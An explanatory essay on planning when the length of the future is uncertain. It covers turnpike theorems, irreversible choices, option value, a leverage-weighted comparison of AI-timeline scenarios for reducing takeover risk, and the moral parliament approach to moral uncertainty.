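Even if the length of the future affects the first decision, the effect may be tiny. Turnpike theorems describe problems in which long and short plans share most of their path. The name comes from the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, and *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes their explanation. The best route for a long drive uses the turnpike, or motorway, even if this adds a few miles at each end, but the best route for a short drive may not.

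*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an example in which an investor divides her money in each period between spending and investment. She wants as much satisfaction as possible from her spending over the whole plan, and money left at the end is worth nothing to her. She should invest nothing with one period left, 25% with two, 31% with three, 33.7% with five, and 34.0% with either ten or a thousand. So once she knows that the end is not close, its exact timing hardly affects how much she should invest now.

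This is true only if the end has a fixed date. If she faces a 10% risk in each period that everything ends, she should invest only 30.6% from the start, even though she can expect ten periods on average. A planner may therefore be able to ignore how far away a fixed end is but still need to estimate the hazard rate.

Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) use a fishery as an example in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*. The best plan brings the fish to 55% of the highest density the habitat can sustain and holds them there until near the end, then switches to fishing at the maximum rate, because fish left in the water have no value in the model. Plans of different lengths all pass through the same middle stage, whether they begin with too few fish or too many.

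### When the length of the future still matters

When an act is irreversible, the best first step can depend on the whole future. Suppose a dam would earn £10 million a year for 50 years but permanently destroy a valley worth £1 million a year. Without discounting, the dam is worth building only if the horizon is shorter than 500 years. If the valley recovered when the dam closed, the dam would be the better choice on every horizon. Turnpike results also require that the planner can reach the shared path with limited loss, which is impossible for a fishery once the fish have died out.

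An opportunity that comes only once has the same effect. Someone planning for the next five years might not bother to collect seeds from the last plants of a dying species, while someone planning for a thousand years would. If they wait until they agree, the plants may be gone.

Plans also diverge when the end may be near, because it makes sense to use up whatever will soon be useless. Grüne's investor saves much less with two periods left than with ten, and the fishing fleet stops protecting its stock. If the fleet is wrong that the end is near, it may have few fish left to rebuild from. Wrongly expecting to continue would lose it only one last large catch.

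In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) proved versions of the theorems for an economy whose conditions change over time, but without uncertainty. These versions therefore don't cover a transformation at an unknown date.

### A fast project, a slow project and a year's delay

A planner whose choice does depend on the future may need only a rough estimate. Suppose a fast project yields 10 units of benefit whatever happens, while a slow one at the same price yields 30, but only if no catastrophe or transformation intervenes. If q is the chance of no such event, the slow project yields 30q on average, so it is better if q is above one third. Someone who puts q at 40% and someone who puts it at 90% should therefore both choose the slow project.

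With a constant yearly risk, a one-third chance that no event occurs before the slow project is finished means a risk of about 11% a year if the project takes ten years, 5.5% if it takes twenty and 2.2% if it takes fifty. As with the fast and slow charitable programmes, the fast project is better only if the risk is quite high or the slow project takes many decades.

The planner also has a flexible option, which is to spend a year on groundwork that either project could use, such as hiring staff, and then choose. By that time she will know whether the event is coming. The delay reduces the benefit by a fifth, so the fast project yields 8 units and the slow one 24. On average she gets 24q + 8(1 − q).

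| Chance of no event | Fast project now | Slow project now | Groundwork, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 33% | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 80% | 10 | 24 | 20.8 |

The flexible option is best if the chance of no event is between 12.5% and 57%. Its advantage is greatest at one third, where the other two projects are equally good. Economists call this advantage option value, and it comes entirely from the chance to learn something and act on it. If she learned nothing during the year, she would get either 8 or 24q, which is always worse than starting one of the projects at once.

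The news also has to be reliable. If it is right four times out of five and the chance of no event is one third, the flexible option yields 11.2 units, still more than 10. If that chance is one half, the flexible option yields 13.6, less than the 15 she would get by starting the slow project immediately. Waiting is also worth less if the slow project is available only this year, or if the event comes without warning.

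Businesses often plan for several periods, carry out only the first step, and then plan again with new forecasts. Sethi and Sorger, in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, argue that this practice is useful largely because forecasting is expensive. Wagner adds that a rule of thumb can beat an exact solution when a firm keeps revising its forecasts, because the exact solution is calculated for forecasts that will soon change.

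### Weighting a scenario by what one can change in it

So far the planner has weighted each future by its probability and by what each project would yield in it. Under this weighting, even a likely future may have no bearing on her choice. If there is a 90% chance that her work will make no difference, she should choose her project based on the other 10%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They use "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes about. For someone who wants to stop AI from taking control from people, the weight on each scenario is

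probability of the scenario × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

People who favour preparing for 2027 usually expect the risk to be higher then, and fewer people to be working on it, than at later dates. MacAskill and Taylor reply that later dates give people more time to understand the problem and build up resources. They report that the effective altruism community is growing by 10–25% a year, a rate at which its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

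Their main addition is the third term. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, Taylor puts the value at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's figures for the same years are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both expect a very early date to raise the risk that a few people seize power, and a very late date to give authoritarian countries more influence.

If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, a person should aim at 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by 29% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one, on Taylor's figures, or by 54% more on MacAskill's. If she thinks 2035 is two and a half times as likely as 2027, she would need to reduce the risk by 3.2 times as much on Taylor's figures, or 3.9 times as much on MacAskill's.

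The answer also depends on what she has to offer. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well do the most good by preparing for 2027. They think funders should look closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. People who work on other problems, such as preventing coups that use AI, should tentatively look to 2045. Their work helps only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if the technology arrives later.

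These figures are guesses, and MacAskill and Taylor say that on another day they might have put the highest value on 2027. The method is more useful than the ranking. It can rule out some plans without estimating their value. For example, a project that starts in December 2026 and takes two years will come too late for the 2027 scenario.

A researcher may sensibly spend her career preparing for very early AI while thinking it unlikely, if her work would make more difference in that scenario. This leverage is a reason to work on the scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

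### When the disagreement is about values

New evidence can settle a disagreement about dates, but not one about whether people who do not yet exist matter morally. The break-even calculation does not help either, because it needs a common unit, and a donor who is unsure whether to accept a person-affecting or an impersonal view has no obvious way to compare benefits between the two.

She could split her money according to her confidence in each view. If she is evenly divided, half goes to malaria nets for people alive now and half to protecting later generations from extinction. This method is simple, and it doesn't give one view the whole budget just because the stakes are enormous according to that view.

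But a fixed split can produce a worse result on both views. Suppose she gives £10,000 a year. This year another donor will double any gift to the malaria charity, and next year someone will double gifts to the extinction project. If she splits her money evenly each year, each cause receives £15,000 over the two years. If she gives everything to malaria this year and everything to the extinction project next year, each receives £20,000. Some choices also can't be split, such as whether to launch a superintelligence.

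The "moral parliament" allows for trades of this kind. Bostrom (2009) sketched it as "a kind of metaphor" that he did not think exactly correct, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed it further. The donor imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But they bargain as though each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, which gives a majority a reason to make concessions.

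Suppose 60 delegates hold the person-affecting view and 40 the impersonal view. Each group rates three options on its own scale from 0 to 10:

| Option | Person-affecting rating | Impersonal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 |
| Pandemic prevention | 8 | 8 |
| Refuges to rebuild civilisation | 0 | 10 |

If each group votes for its favourite, the first expects 6 from the lottery and the second expects 4. Both do better by agreeing on pandemic prevention, which gives each 8. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 delegates would have chosen nets. The parliament doesn't have to compare the two scales, and a view gets no extra delegates for implying that 10²⁴ lives are at stake.

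Majority preferences in a parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose three views have equal numbers of delegates. The first ranks nets above schools above refuges, the second schools above refuges above nets, and the third refuges above nets above schools. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer nets to schools, two thirds prefer schools to refuges, and two thirds prefer refuges to nets. The donor would have no stable ranking if offered only two of the options at a time.

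Newberry and Ord accept this as a major theoretical defect. The parliament could avoid it by settling every choice of a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out the result. They also regard this kind of inconsistency as almost unavoidable for any method that prevents a tiny chance of a vast gain from dominating, unless the method is too risk-averse.
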